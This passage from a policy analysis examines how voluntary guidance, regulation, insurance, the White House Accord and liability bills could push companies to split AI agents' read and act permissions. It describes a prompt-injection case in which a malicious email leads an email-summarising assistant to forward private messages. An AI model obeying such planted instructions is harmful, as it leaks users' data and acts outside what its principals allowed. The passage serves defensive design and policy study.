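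A vendor under strain could also keep the check but sell it only to customers on higher plans. Anderson quotes the nineteenth-century French economist Jules Dupuit on railway companies that left third-class carriages without roofs. A roof cost little, but passengers who could afford second class would pay for it to avoid riding without one. Withholding a safety check is tempting for a similar reason, because large companies will pay for it and small ones often can't judge what they are missing. Anthropic did the opposite with auto mode, giving it to individual subscribers by default before it reached Enterprise customers.

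### What outsiders require

An outside rule can require a company to separate its agents, reward the company for doing so, or require only a good result and let the company choose the method.

| Source of pressure | Who has to comply | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's guidance on language models | Nobody; it is voluntary | Recommends fewer tools, narrower permissions and checks outside the model |
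| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody; it is voluntary | A process for managing risks, with no particular design |
| NIST's general security controls | US federal agencies | Requires narrow permissions on most systems, but not a split between reading and acting |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of listed high-risk systems, and makers of general-purpose models | Mostly results, such as suitable cybersecurity and effective human oversight |
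| Insurers | Companies that want cover | Can reward separation through prices and exclusions |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Results, with monitoring and an auditor |
| Liability clause in the draft SAFE AI Act | Nobody yet | Would reward whatever prevents harm to third parties |

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, comes closest to recommending separation by name. Its 2025 list for language-model applications includes "excessive agency", meaning more tools, permissions or independence than a job needs. In one example, an assistant only has to summarise emails but uses a mailbox tool that can also send them, so a malicious email can make it forward private messages. The remedy is a tool that can only read emails. OWASP also advises developers to enforce permissions in the systems an agent uses instead of letting the model decide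 what it may do.

The US standards agency NIST has a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must follow, including separation of duties and least privilege. The control on separation of duties is about people's jobs, while least privilege also covers programs that act for people, so it would stop an agency from giving an agent administrator rights it doesn't need. But an invoice assistant needs to read mail and make payments, and a single agent with exactly those two permissions could arguably comply. In August 2025 NIST proposed versions of the catalogue for single agents and for multi-agent systems, which could close that gap if they set limits for each part.

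The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, is legally binding but less specific about design. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge creditworthiness, must resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour, and people must be able to oversee them. An assistant that only pays a company's bills isn't listed as high-risk. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for the listed uses until December 2027 at the latest. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. A company could cite separation as evidence that it had met any of these duties, but it could also cite a well-trained model and a vigilant employee.

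Rules about results are hard to enforce when harm is rare. To be 95% confident that an agent causes harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, an auditor would need to see about 300,000 tasks without an incident. The company with 2,600 payments a year would take about 115 years to make that many. An auditor therefore has to attack the system or inspect its design, and by inspecting it can find out fairly quickly whether the reader agent has the bank password.

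Insurers could do this kind of inspection. Anderson mentions that the insurance industry already has laboratories that test equipment for its member companies. But many insurers now seem to be moving away from covering AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to strengthen the market and speed up adoption. The effect on separation would depend on the terms of coverage. If insurance excludes losses caused by AI, the deployer bears them and has more reason to keep a boundary. If it covers 80% of losses regardless of the agent's design, the deployer moves from the first row of the table to the second. A premium 2 cents per task lower for a divided agent would be enough to reverse the decision in that row.

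In the White House Accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made a set of commitments to the Trump administration. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post from December 4, 2026, reports that by December 31 the companies are to form internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for internal controls. The controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day.

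A boundary would be one good way to prevent unexpected access, but the published commitments don't mention one, and companies might be able to meet them by monitoring a single agent. The commitments also don't bind the thousands of companies that build agents on these firms' models. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the news site Semafor's description of the Accord as nonbinding.

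Companies that hire their own auditors under the Accord will have an incentive to choose lenient ones, as vendors did in the security evaluations Anderson describes. Under an early American scheme, the government evaluated the products it intended to use. Under the European and then international schemes that followed, vendors paid commercial laboratories, which gave them a reason to look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. Officials could withdraw a laboratory's licence, but the international scheme never proved satisfactory in the half-dozen or so disputed cases in which Anderson took part.

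The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which is closer to the early American scheme. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an agent obeyed a malicious email and sent job applicants' details to a stranger, the applicants might have a claim. A company whose invoice assistant gave away the company's money probably wouldn't, because the company is the user, not a third party.

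Such a clause would reward separation only indirectly, and mainly where the developer controls the design. Anthropic could reduce its liability by keeping the checker in Claude Code. It has much less control over an assistant that a customer builds on its model, so it might put more effort into training the model to resist attacks, or require customers to separate risky permissions. The bill has one Republican backer, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors also promise civil penalties for violations.

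Other proposals would place the losses differently. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties want users of advanced models, as well as their makers, to face civil and criminal liability. Liability for users would directly affect the deployer's share of the losses, and the deployer usually decides whether an invoice assistant has one part or four. The Trump administration also supports using liability to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who will pay.

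Contracts can undo much of this if a developer requires its customers to cover any damages. A model product-liability bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses. Under the same bill, courts would consider human control mechanisms and security protocols when deciding whether a model is defective, so having kept a boundary could help a company in court even if the boundary failed. A companion bill from Future of Life Institute (2026) would instead impose strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so a boundary would benefit the developer only to the extent that it prevented harm.
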